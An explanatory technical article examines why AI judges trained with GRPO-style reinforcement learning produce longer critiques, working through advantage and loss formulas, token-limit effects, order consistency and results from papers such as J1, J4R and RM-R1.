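# Why AI judges write longer critiques as reinforcement learning proceeds, and whether the length helps

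## Training a judge on whether its verdict is right

A generative judge is a language model that reads other models' answers, writes a critique of them and ends with a verdict or a score. Developers use such judges to compare models on benchmarks and to supply the reward when they train other models. In the second use, the judge is often called a generative reward model. Older reward models output only a number. With a generative judge, all the text before the verdict or score counts as the critique, including any passage marked as "thinking".

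In 2025 several groups began to train judges by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A judge gets a higher score for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. The score doesn't depend on length, yet the average critique often grows longer during training. This growth is critique-length inflation, and the term applies whether or not the longer critiques lead to better verdicts.

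*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The question comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base b those numerals mean b + 7 and 9b + 7. Both answers derive b = 7(k − 1)/(9 − k), where k is the quotient, and try values of k one by one. Answer A stops at k = 7, which gives b = 21, and reports 21. Answer B goes on to k = 8, finds b = 49 as well, and reports the sum, 70. The judge's critique, about a hundred words long, points out that A treated 21 as the only base while B found both, and it correctly picks B. Even this short critique is repetitive, since its second paragraph makes the same two points as its first.

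### Why a simple rule can mark a verdict

A program can mark that output just by comparing its last label with the one in the dataset. As Xu and colleagues observe, a judge has few possible outcomes (A or B for a pair, perhaps 1 to 5 for a single answer), so judging is well suited to rewards that a rule can compute.

A judge can be trained this way even on questions that have no checkable answer. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 user prompts from the WildChat collection, many of them requests with no single correct reply. For each prompt, a model wrote a distorted version and then answered that version instead. This answer was deliberately worse than a good answer to the original prompt, so the correct verdict was known. *J1* also used 5,000 mathematics prompts, where the worse answer was one that did not match the known solution.

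A reward for the verdict alone is a coarse signal. A judge that guesses at random between two replies is right half the time, so a critique can earn the full reward without contributing to the verdict. It can also earn the reward while being partly wrong. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two judges comparing replies to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Reply A is a bare list, and reply B explains each symptom. The judge that picks B, the preferred reply, gives accuracy the most weight and faults A for listing vision loss, which it calls untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so the objection is at best overstated. A reward based only on the verdict would not penalize the judge for it.

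### One step of GRPO

All three projects train their judges with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on math problems.

The judge first writes several critiques of the same pair. Sampling is random, so they differ. Take four critiques of the number-base pair, and suppose that three end in the verdict B and one in A. The rule then hands out the rewards, here 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO next converts each reward r into an advantage, which measures how much better that critique did than its group:

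Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433. Each correct critique therefore gets 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens (word pieces) in the three correct critiques and lowers the probability of those in the wrong one, in proportion to the advantage and averaged over each critique's length. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Training then moves on to other pairs. Real groups are usually larger than four. Chen and colleagues sample 7 critiques per pair, Xu and colleagues sample 32, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

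With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula depends only on the share p of correct verdicts in the group. A correct critique gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If all the verdicts agree with the label, or none do, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the usual remedy, a tiny constant that stabilises the standard deviation. In a nearly unanimous group, the rare verdicts get large advantages, positive or negative. One wrong verdict among 32 gets about −5.6, while each of the 31 correct ones gets +0.18. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias in the method, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

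The formula also makes the exact size of the reward irrelevant. Chen and colleagues give +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, while Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 and 0. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, accuracy rose from 42.0 to 44.9 percent on one benchmark and fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on another, which has only 205 pairs. Unless the runs differed in some other way (in how they scored an output with no readable verdict, say), GRPO should have treated the two rewards as the same, so most of that movement is probably chance. A gain of two or three points that accompanies longer critiques may also be chance.

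How GRPO assigns credit within a critique matters most for the question of length. When only the final outcome earns a reward, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token of the output the same advantage. In the number-base critique, the sentence that catches the missing base and the paragraph that repeats it both get +0.58 per token. In a critique that ends in the wrong verdict, every token gets −1.73, including those in valid checks.

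Training can separate useful text from the rest only by comparing critiques. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a habit that appears equally in all four critiques receives 0.58 from each of the three with correct verdicts and -1.73 from the other, for a net of zero. A habit that tends to accompany correct verdicts is reinforced, whether or not it helped produce them. But if a judge repeats itself mainly on easy pairs, the repetition isn't reinforced just because those pairs are easy, since each group contains critiques of only one pair.

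*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. A trainer could use it to reward a check without rewarding its repetition, but someone would have to score every step of every critique. The verdict reward is appealing because it needs only one label per pair.

### Starting points, formats and tests

In a cold start, reinforcement learning begins with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which follows requests but has had no special training as a judge. In a warm start, the developers first fine-tune the model on reasoning examples from a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write judgments for slightly under 9,000 pairs. About a quarter were incorrect, and for those they gave OpenAI's o3 the right answer and asked it for a corrected argument. A warm-started judge has thus partly learned its teachers' response length before the first reward,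 which affects where its length curve starts. Comparisons between cold and warm starts can also hide other differences. The cold-start runs in *RM-R1*, for example, gave a point for correct formatting, while the warm-start runs did not.

The judges so far have been pairwise, meaning they see two answers and pick one. A pointwise judge sees a single answer and scores it. Labels for single answers are hard to get, so Whitehouse and colleagues train their pointwise judge on pairs. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and it earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

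The order of the two answers can change a pairwise judge's verdict. In the *J1* tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an untrained judge, was right on 67.4 percent of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3 percent in the other. It was right in both orders on only 32.3 percent. Independent coin tosses would be right in both orders on 25 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent in a single order, and a judge that always picks the first answer would never be right in both. Pointwise judges score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect them, but they can give both answers the same score, which leaves the pair undecided.

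Papers in this area often use three benchmarks. RewardBench has about 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, in the categories of chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The judge has to pick the preferred answer, and papers usually report accuracy with the two answers shown in a single order. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content and avoid favoring an answer for its style. It covers chat, safety, mathematics and code, and is also usually scored in a single order. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which a strong model, GPT-4o, answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. It requires the right verdict in both orders, so a score of 60 on JudgeBench is better than a 60 on either of the others.

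With 350 pairs, sampling error alone is also considerable. A judge near 50 percent on JudgeBench has a standard error of about 2.7 points.

### What a longer critique would have to buy

If a judge's critiques grow by half during training while its accuracy climbs, the added length may not be what improved its accuracy. Training could have taught the judge which errors to look for while the critiques grew longer for other reasons. Length and accuracy would then be correlated because both rise with the number of training steps, even if neither affects the other. Testing whether the added text improves accuracy requires changing the length of the critiques while holding the rest of the judge as fixed as possible.

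A convenient measure for such comparisons is accuracy gained per added token, the change in accuracy divided by the change in average critique length. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time with 500-token critiques and 72 percent with 1,000-token critiques, it gains 0.4 percentage points per hundred added tokens. If another 1,000 tokens raise its accuracy to 73 percent, the gain over that stretch is 0.1 points per hundred. The measure is informative only when the comparison is fair. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge writes six times as much as the 7-billion-parameter J4R judge and scores ten points lower, but the two also differ in size, training data and starting model, so dividing the accuracy gap by the length gap would be meaningless.

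Accuracy is the purpose of a judge, but the rate also matters, mostly because of the computing involved. Xu and colleagues use a standard approximation in which the computing needed for a critique is twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, at 1,792 tokens per critique on JudgeBench, needs about 30 times as much computing per verdict as their own judge at 270. Model size accounts for a factor of roughly 4.6 and critique length for a factor of 6.6.

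These factors add up quickly when the judge supplies rewards for training another model. The training set in *DeepSeekMath* had around 144,000 questions, and sampling 64 outputs for each gives about 9.2 million outputs in a single pass. If a generative judge had scored each output separately, critiques of 270 tokens would have totaled about 2.5 billion tokens, and critiques of 1,792 tokens about 16.5 billion. Longer critiques also delay training, because a language model produces its tokens in sequence and the model in training cannot update until the rewards are in. A developer could use the extra tokens in other ways, such as sampling several short critiques of the same pair and taking a majority vote.

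## How a reward that ignores length can still change it

A verdict reward has no term for length, but training on it can make critiques longer or shorter in at least three ways. First, if the longer critiques of a pair reach the right verdict more often than the shorter ones, they get positive advantages more often, and training makes long critiques more likely. Second, the original GRPO loss divides each critique's contribution by the number of tokens in it. Third, a critique that reaches the token limit ends before its verdict and gets no reward, so the limit penalizes the longest critiques.

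A learned score used as a reward may itself depend on length. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), such a score was lower for longer responses, even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. Training on the score shortened responses by 35 percent. After the strongest correction for this bias, training lengthened them by 34 percent instead. A verdict reward avoids this bias because it only compares two labels.

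### Selection among critiques of one pair

GRPO compares each critique only with others of the same pair, so selection favors length only if longer critiques score higher than shorter ones of the same pair. Figures that pool many questions can't show whether longer responses are better on a given question. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens in its correct answers to a set of competition problems and 11,519 in its wrong ones. In *Unlocking the Critic*, accuracy fell from 0.92 in the shortest tenth of responses to 0.14 among those at the token limit. Hard questions draw both longer answers and more mistakes, so a model could produce these figures even if its longer attempts were the better ones on every question.

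Selection should also be weaker in pairwise judging than in problem solving, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the decisive error in 60 percent of cases when it writes long critiques and guesses in the rest, but always guesses when it writes short ones. It is then right 80 percent of the time with long critiques and 50 percent with short ones, a gap of 30 points. On an open question, where a guess is almost never right, the same ability would produce a gap of about 60 points.

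### Dividing by length, with numbers

Suppose a group has four critiques, three correct ones of 200, 300 and 400 tokens and a wrong one of 800. As in the earlier example, the advantages are +0.577 for each correct critique and −1.732 for the wrong one. Because the original loss averages over a critique's tokens, each token's push is the advantage divided by the critique's length. The loss also divides by the group size, which scales all four critiques equally. The last row shows the push if the wrong critique were only 200 tokens long.

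| Verdict | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push per token, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.577 | +2.89 |
| Correct | 300 | +0.577 | +1.92 |
| Correct | 400 | +0.577 | +1.44 |
| Wrong | 800 | −1.732 | −2.17 |
| Wrong, if shorter | 200 | −1.732 | −8.66 |

Dividing by length reinforces each token of the 200-token correct critique twice as strongly as each token of the 400-token one. At 800 tokens, the wrong critique gets a quarter of the per-token penalty it would get at 200. This favors short correct critiques and weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong ones. The two tendencies push the average length in opposite directions, so the net effect isn't obvious.

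A toy model helps to see the balance. Suppose that the judge stops after any token with a fixed probability q, and that training can change only q. A critique of L tokens has probability q(1 − q)^(L − 1), and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to the log-odds of stopping is 1 − qL. GRPO weights this by A/L, where A is the advantage, and adds up the group:

Σ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ)(1 − qLᵢ) = Σ Aᵢ/Lᵢ − q Σ Aᵢ = Σ Aᵢ/Lᵢ

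The advantages sum to zero, so the second term vanishes and the push toward stopping is the sum of the per-token pushes. For the group with the 800-token wrong critique, this sum is about +4.1 thousandths, so critiques get shorter. For the group with the 200-token wrong critique, it is −2.4 thousandths, so they get longer. The sum is zero when the wrong critique is 277 tokens long, which is the harmonic mean of the three correct lengths.

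In this model, a long wrong critique still shortens the average, even though dividing by length reduces the penalty on each of its tokens. But the division can reverse the direction of change when wrong critiques vary a lot in length. For example, suppose two correct critiques have 300 tokens each and an advantage of +1, while two wrong ones have 150 and 800 tokens and an advantage of −1. The advantages divided by length sum to −0.00125, so critiques get longer. The short wrong critique contributes most of the negative part of that sum. Without the division, the change depends on the difference between the average lengths, 475 tokens for the wrong critiques and 300 for the correct ones, and critiques get shorter. A real judge's decision to stop depends on what it has written so far, so this model doesn't predict whether critiques will get longer or shorter in an actual run.

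### The correction in Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that part of the growth in output length may come from the loss, and that researchers have too readily taken the growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it divides each output's loss by a constant, such as the token budget, instead of by the output's length.

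In the group of four, each token of a correct critique now gets +0.25 and each token of the wrong one gets −0.75, all divided by the same constant. Each token of the wrong critique therefore gets three times the push of a token in a correct one, whatever their lengths. Under the original loss, each token of the 800-token wrong critique got only three quarters of the push of a token in the 200-token correct one.

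The justification starts from the expected reward, which training should raise. The gradient of the expected reward is an average over sampled outputs, where each output contributes its reward times the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves that average unchanged, and no step in the derivation divides by the length of the output. Liu and colleagues assume no penalty for drifting from a reference model, whereas Xu and colleagues keep a small one in their judge training, with a coefficient of 0.0001.

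An unbiased update points, on average, toward higher expected reward, so it will still lengthen critiques if longer ones earn more. The experiments of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with a 1/0 reward, and outputs lengthened as the reward rose under both the original loss and Dr. GRPO. With the original loss, outputs kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. Dr. GRPO also reduced length growth, compared with the original loss, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra mathematical pre-training.

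This is good evidence that the loss can inflate length. But the two runs differed in both of the changed terms, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from division by length. *RL in Name Only* (2025) offers weaker support. It found that a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. This fits the idea that incorrect responses drive the growth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the division either.

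Division by length is common. Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds, although the PPO formula has no such term. Whitehouse and colleagues used one of the five, the verl library, for their judge, though that doesn't establish which version of the loss they ran. Xu and colleagues' published loss for their judge includes both the division by length and the standard deviation.

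### The objection from *Concise Reasoning*

Fatemi and colleagues think this account "misses important details". A longer output has a larger denominator, but it also has more tokens in the sum being divided. When an update begins, the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one is 1, so the average ratio is 1 whether the critique has 200 tokens or 800. The wrong critique in the example therefore contributes a loss of 1.73 at either length.

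The objection is correct about the value of the loss, and it refutes the argument that a long wrong critique has a smaller loss at the start of an update. But training follows the loss's gradient, which still weights each token by A/L, as in the table, so the push on each token is unchanged.

They replace that argument with a theorem on what they call GRPO prolixity. For an output that ends in a stop token, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss if the advantage is negative, and raising it does so if the advantage is positive. The proof holds every earlier token's probability fixed, so the only part of the loss that can change is −(A/T) times the stop token's probability ratio, where A is the advantage and T is the output's length. The sign of this term depends only on A. Clipping limits how far the ratio can move before the loss stops falling.

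Since T only scales this term, the theorem also holds without the division by length, so it describes a pressure that Dr. GRPO leaves in place. Its main limitation is that it treats the prefix as fixed. In the 800-token wrong critique, the negative advantage lowers the probability of the stop token, but it also lowers the probability of the 799 tokens before it, and the judge could have stopped at any of those positions instead. In the toy model, a wrong critique makes stopping less likely only if it is shorter than the judge's average length, 1/q. Fatemi and colleagues call a negative advantage "a sufficient condition for encouraging longer responses", but it is sufficient only while the prefix stays fixed.

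Another of their theorems compares two correct outputs that have the same advantage but different lengths. It assumes that the first token determines which output the model writes, and that clipping doesn't affect that token. If the two first tokens also start out equally likely, the one leading to the shorter output generally gets the stronger push. This happens because of the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the division that Liu and colleagues criticize, so the two papers agree on correct outputs.

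In experiments with correctness rewards, outputs have become shorter in some cases and longer in others. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three small sets of competition problems that it initially solved 16, 25 and 37.5 percent of the time. As accuracy rose, outputs became shorter in every set, under both PPO and GRPO. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a related method that compares each output with the average of the others in its group. Average length over four benchmarks fell from 6,612 tokens to 6,061. On the easiest benchmark, which consists of grade-school math problems, average length rose from 1,683 tokens to 1,921, while accuracy rose from 81.2 to 85.1 percent.

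### Critiques that run out of tokens

A token limit especially hurts a pairwise judge's reward. A judge that runs out of tokens before giving a verdict misses a reward that would average 0.5 even if it chose at random. A model that runs out while solving an open problem often loses little reward, because a guess at that point would almost certainly have been wrong.

The prolixity theorem doesn't cover a critique cut off at the length limit, because that critique contains no stop token, so its whole penalty falls on tokens where the judge kept writing. In the toy model, a cut-off critique drops out of the sum of A/L. If the 800-token critique had hit the limit, the push toward stopping would rise from 4.1 to about 6.3 thousandths. Dividing by length still makes the penalty per token small, but the limit favors shorter critiques whether or not the loss divides by length.

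A reward for correct formatting can strengthen this effect. Xu and colleagues add 0.5 for a well-formatted output and subtract 0.5 otherwise. If a missing verdict counts as bad formatting, a correct critique gets a reward of 1.5, a wrong one 0.5, and one cut off before its verdict −0.5. In a group with two correct critiques, one wrong and one cut off, the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. With only the verdict reward, the wrong critique and the cut-off one would both have an advantage of −1. The size of these effects depends on how often critiques reach the length limit, and a limit of several thousand tokens will rarely affect a judge that writes a few hundred.

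### Guesses, unanimous groups and penalties for wrong verdicts

On a math problem beyond the model's ability, every answer in the group is wrong, so the reward gives no signal. A judge can still guess correctly on a pair beyond its ability, so its rewards usually vary within the group. If it guesses at random, a group of seven critiques is unanimous only once in 64 times, and a group of 32 practically never. The judge therefore receives advantages of ordinary size for verdicts that have nothing to do with its critiques. Because these advantages are also unrelated to length, they can lengthen critiques in one update and shorten them in the next, but over many pairs neither selection nor division by length consistently favors longer or shorter critiques.

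Xu and colleagues interpret verdicts that change with the order of the answers as random guessing, but a fixed preference for the first answer would produce the same inconsistency. With that preference, all the critiques would be right in one order and all wrong in the other. GRPO compares critiques within a group, so neither order would provide a training signal. Xu and colleagues change this by also comparing 16 critiques from each order as one group of 32, half of which would be right.

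When every output in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty for drifting from the reference model still affects training, if the developers use one. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems that it could never solve, and its outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suspect that short outputs incur a smaller drift penalty. Pairs that a judge always gets right also leave only the drift penalty, so it could shorten critiques late in training, although four problems are thin evidence.

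A reward of −1 for wrong verdicts, in place of 0, might also seem likely to affect length. Under GRPO it can't do so by itself, because the match between the two rewards in the earlier group of four holds for any group with mixed verdicts. If r is the 1/0 reward, the 1/−1 reward is 2r − 1, with a group mean of 2·mean(r) − 1 and a standard deviation of 2·std(r). The advantage is then

((2r − 1) − (2·mean(r) − 1)) / (2·std(r)) = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

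which is the same as before. If two GRPO runs that differ only in this penalty produce critiques of different lengths, the penalty isn't the cause.

The result requires a reward with only two values. If a wrong verdict earns −1 and a missing one still earns 0, running out of tokens scores better than being wrong, so the token limit discourages long critiques less. Dr. GRPO doesn't standardize rewards, so the penalty doubles every advantage and makes updates larger. PPO doesn't standardize rewards within a group either, and Fatemi and colleagues argue that under its usual settings negative rewards favor longer outputs. They used PPO to train a model on four problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and the loss fell as the outputs grew longer. A penalty for wrong verdicts could therefore lengthen the critiques of a judge trained with PPO.

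### Telling the routes apart

Selection is the easiest to check, since the training run already produces the data. For every pair with mixed verdicts, a developer can compare the average length of the correct critiques with that of the wrong ones. If the correct ones are longer, selection favors length, even if the extra text didn't help produce the correct verdicts. The developer should count cut-off critiques separately, since they are always long and wrong and could hide the pattern among the rest.

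Testing whether division by length makes critiques longer requires two runs that differ only in whether the loss divides by each critique's own length or by a constant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs lengthen and accuracy doesn't improve. That is reasonable to try, but those symptoms don't show that division by length is the cause, because selection can also lengthen critiques for accuracy gains too small to show up on a test of a few hundred pairs. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a cleaner experiment would keep that division and change only the length term. The choice of constant matters because both runs need updates of similar size, and Fatemi and colleagues calculate that removing length from the denominator multiplies the loss by roughly 1,000 to 30,000.

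The share of critiques that reach the token limit gives a first indication of whether the limit is affecting length. A developer could then raise the limit, or leave cut-off critiques out of the update, and see whether the rest grow longer.

No judge study seems to have made these measurements. Xu and colleagues, whose critiques ended up nearly 50 percent longer, and Whitehouse and colleagues both plot average length and average reward over training. The averages combine correct and wrong critiques, and easy and hard pairs. Xu and colleagues also compare training methods, starting models and group sizes, and Whitehouse and colleagues compare rewards, prompts and judge formats, but none of these comparisons varies the length term or the token limit alone. Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO directly, but they used models that solve math problems, where a guess earns almost no reward.

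## What the training curves show

In some published runs, judges' critiques grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. In others, they shrank, shrank and then grew, or settled at a fixed length. Rewards also rose in runs where length fell or stayed level, so a judge can improve without writing more. It is harder to tell whether longer critiques helped the judges that wrote them, and the answer depends partly on how benchmarks count a correct verdict.

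### Runs in which critiques grew

Xu and colleagues report the clearest case of critiques growing longer. They trained CompassJudger-7B, which its developers had already trained as a judge, on about 10,000 pairs of answers to math problems and logical reading questions, rewarding both verdict and format. Critiques grew steadily and ended nearly 50 percent longer than they began. The finished judge's critiques average 270 tokens on JudgeBench, so if they grew in the same proportion there, they began at around 180. Accuracy rose from 49.1 to 56.9 percent on JudgeBench and from 37.7 to 45.0 percent on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that the same group assembled.

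The reward climbed quickly in the first quarter of training and slowly afterwards, whereas length grew steadily. If every added token had raised the reward equally, the reward should have risen steadily too. Format may account for some of the early climb, because models often learn a format quickly. A well-formatted critique scores a full point more than a badly formatted one, which is as much as a correct verdict adds. Accuracy on the two benchmarks improved fairly evenly over training, so it tracks length more closely than the reward does. But anything else the judge learned gradually would track length just as well.

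Critiques also lengthened steadily in Chen and colleagues' cold-start run, which began with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but near the end training became unstable and the reward dropped sharply. They prompted the judge to sort each question into "chat" or "reasoning", then to write a weighted list of criteria for a chat question or to solve a reasoning question itself before comparing the answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. An overfitted model usually keeps doing well on its training data while getting worse on new data, so overfitting doesn't easily explain a fall in the training reward. The token limit is another possible cause, because the critiques may have grown long enough to reach it before the verdict.

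*JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that its 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter judges both wrote longer outputs as training went on, and that the larger one wrote more. Their reward depends on the judge's scores and confidence as well as its verdict.

### Runs in which critiques shrank or settled

Chen and colleagues repeated their 14-billion-parameter run from a warm start. The critiques were longer from the beginning, then became shorter before lengthening again. The reward rose smoothly throughout, even as the critiques shortened.

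The closest accuracy figures for this comparison come from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the untrained model scored 85.8, a cold-start judge with the full prompt scored 90.8, and the warm-started judge scored 91.4. Reinforcement learning alone therefore produced a gain of 5.0 points, compared with 5.6 with a warm start, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. The 0.6-point difference is about what chance could produce on 3,000 prompts. The warm-started judge had already reached 89.0 after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning added 2.4 points to it. These figures don't show how the dip in length affected the 14-billion-parameter judge, but they suggest that the two routes end at similar accuracy.

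The clearest fall in length comes from a judge of fiction. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to compare two continuations of a story. They began with about 1,400 reasoning examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then applied GRPO. During GRPO, average length fell from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500. However, their discussion of the curve refers to storytelling, so it may plot the story-writing model they trained with the judge rather than the judge itself. The finished judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68 percent of pairs.

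Li and colleagues also modified the plain verdict reward. They multiplied the usual +1 for a correct verdict or −1 for a wrong one by a weight that depends on the judge's confidence, measured by how predictable its tokens were. A correct critique earns 0.5 if the judge is confident and 1.5 if it is unsure. A wrong critique loses 1.5 if the judge is confident and 1 if it is unsure. An unsure critique therefore always scores higher than a confident one with the same verdict. If the judge's confidence varies with length, this weighting alone could change the length.

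Whitehouse and colleagues trained several judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critiques of most of their pairwise judges levelled off at around 500 tokens. They don't describe how much the length changed before that, so these runs don't show whether the critiques grew or shrank. The token limit was 4,096, so it probably didn't cause the levelling.

Whitehouse and colleagues' pointwise judge settled at 300 to 400 tokens per critique, which they attribute to the absence of text comparing two answers. But it has to write two critiques to judge a pair, so it uses 600 to 800 tokens where a pairwise judge uses 500. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge was right on 57.7 percent of pairs and the main pairwise judge on 42.0 percent. The more accurate judge therefore wrote shorter critiques but more text per pair.

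*Rank-R1* (Zhuang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a reranker, a model that reorders search results, rather than a judge. The model reads a query and 20 passages, reasons about them and names the most relevant one. The reward is 1 if both the format and the passage are right and 0 otherwise, so the task closely resembles pairwise judging with more options. The reward rose at all three model sizes (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), but the outputs were on the order of a hundred tokens and did not become noticeably longer.

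The rankings still improved. On a standard web search test that scores the order of the first ten results from 0 to 1, the smallest model's score rose from 0.605 to 0.713 and the largest's from 0.679 to 0.714. In one example, for the query "common minerals list", the untrained model described two passages, listed the other 18 by number as irrelevant, and picked the wrong passage. After training, the model compared only the most relevant passages and picked the right one. This suggests that it learned to use a similar amount of text more effectively, though one example can't establish that.

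| Run | Size and starting point | Length during training |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7B, already a trained judge | Rises steadily, by nearly 50 percent |
| Chen and colleagues, cold start | 14B, instruction-tuned | Rises steadily |
| Chen and colleagues, warm start | The same 14B model, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | Falls, then rises |
| *JudgeLRM* | 3B and 7B | Rises |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, pairwise | 8B, instruction-tuned | Mostly settles near 500 tokens |
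| Whitehouse and colleagues, pointwise | 8B, instruction-tuned | Settles at 300 to 400 tokens |
| Li and colleagues | 7B to 32B, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | Falls from over 3,000 tokens to 1,500–2,500 |
| Zhuang and colleagues (reranker) | 3B, 7B and 14B, instruction-tuned | No noticeable increase |

### How much of the gain is consistency

JudgeBench requires the right verdict with the two answers in either order, so a judge can raise its score by finding more errors or by losing a preference for the first or second answer. We can separate these two effects using the figures from Xu and colleagues.

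Before training, their judge chose the same answer in both orders on 68.9 percent of JudgeBench pairs, and after training on 81.1 percent. The share of pairs it got right both times rose by 7.7 points. But the share it got wrong both times rose as well, by 4.6 points. On the remaining pairs the verdict flipped with the order, so it was right exactly once (assuming that every critique ended in a readable verdict). Average accuracy in a single order is therefore the share right in both orders plus half the share that flipped:

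Before training: 49.1 + 31.1/2 = 64.7

After training: 56.9 + 18.9/2 = 66.3

By this measure, the judge gained 1.6 points. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the same calculation gives a rise from 53.4 to 54.8. Gains of this size could be due to chance. Most of the improvement that accompanied the longer critiques was therefore in consistency.

Their method targets consistency directly by comparing critiques from both orders in one group. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary GRPO on the same data, with equal numbers of A and B labels, the judge reached 52.0 percent on JudgeBench and chose the same answer in both orders on 73.4 percent of pairs. The grouping alone can explain the additional consistency. Longer critiques may also have helped, since a judge that works through both answers may depend less on their order. A length curve for the ordinary GRPO run would help test this, but Xu and colleagues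 plot only the run with their own method.

Whitehouse and colleagues' smaller judge shows a similar pattern on JudgeBench. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders rose from 54.9 to 57.3 percent, while the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3 to 42.0 percent. Greater consistency can't be the whole explanation here, because the judge also improved on benchmarks that use a single order, from 69.5 to 85.7 on RewardBench and from 54.0 to 73.4 on RM-Bench.

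Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter judge, which scored 60.0 on JudgeBench. The Llama model it was trained from scored 48.6. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same Llama model on 800,000 long reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and that version scored 46.0. This comparison can't show whether longer critiques make judging worse, because Whitehouse and colleagues don't report the length of the DeepSeek model's critiques and plot training lengths only for their 8-billion-parameter judges.

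The results across benchmarks also suggest that something other than length explains the trained judge's lead. It beats the distilled model by 0.2, 1.8, 1.9 and 6.4 points on the four test sets that use a single order, and by 14.0 and 14.7 points on the two that require the right verdict in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on both orders of every pair, whereas the distilled model had no such training, so the large gaps most likely come from a difference in consistency. The pattern is less clear at 8 billion parameters, where the trained judge also leads by 12 points on RewardBench. At either size, the comparison tests the effect of training a model to judge and doesn't show whether longer critiques help.

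### Whether the starting point or the task explains the direction

Zhuang and colleagues offer two explanations for why their curves stayed flat, while DeepSeek reported lengthening for DeepSeek-R1. They started from instruction-tuned models, which already reason sensibly, while DeepSeek started from a base model. They also note that finding a relevant passage is simpler than math or coding, so long reasoning may not be necessary.

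Starting from an instruction-tuned model can't be enough to keep critiques from getting longer. Critiques lengthened steadily in Chen and colleagues' cold-start run, which used the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct model as the largest reranker. They also lengthened with CompassJudger-7B, which had even more relevant prior training.

Task difficulty fits these runs better. Xu and colleagues trained on mathematics and logic, and Chen and colleagues included thousands of math and code pairs. The argument is stronger because a random choice among 20 passages is right 5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a pair, so lucky guesses do less to hide any advantage of longer outputs. If longer outputs had found the right passage more often, training should have made outputs longer. The flat curves suggest that length didn't help. But the two 14-billion-parameter runs also differ in their prompts,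 and a judge instructed to solve the problem itself has much more room to lengthen its output.

Responses don't always grow longer on hard tasks either. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes GRPO training on reasoning about code, in which the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 while responses became shorter. The paper attributes the shortening partly to the task, since GRPO has also shortened responses in code generation. The other reason it gives is that the model's reasoning was long and repetitive after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning discouraged responses that exceeded the allowed length.

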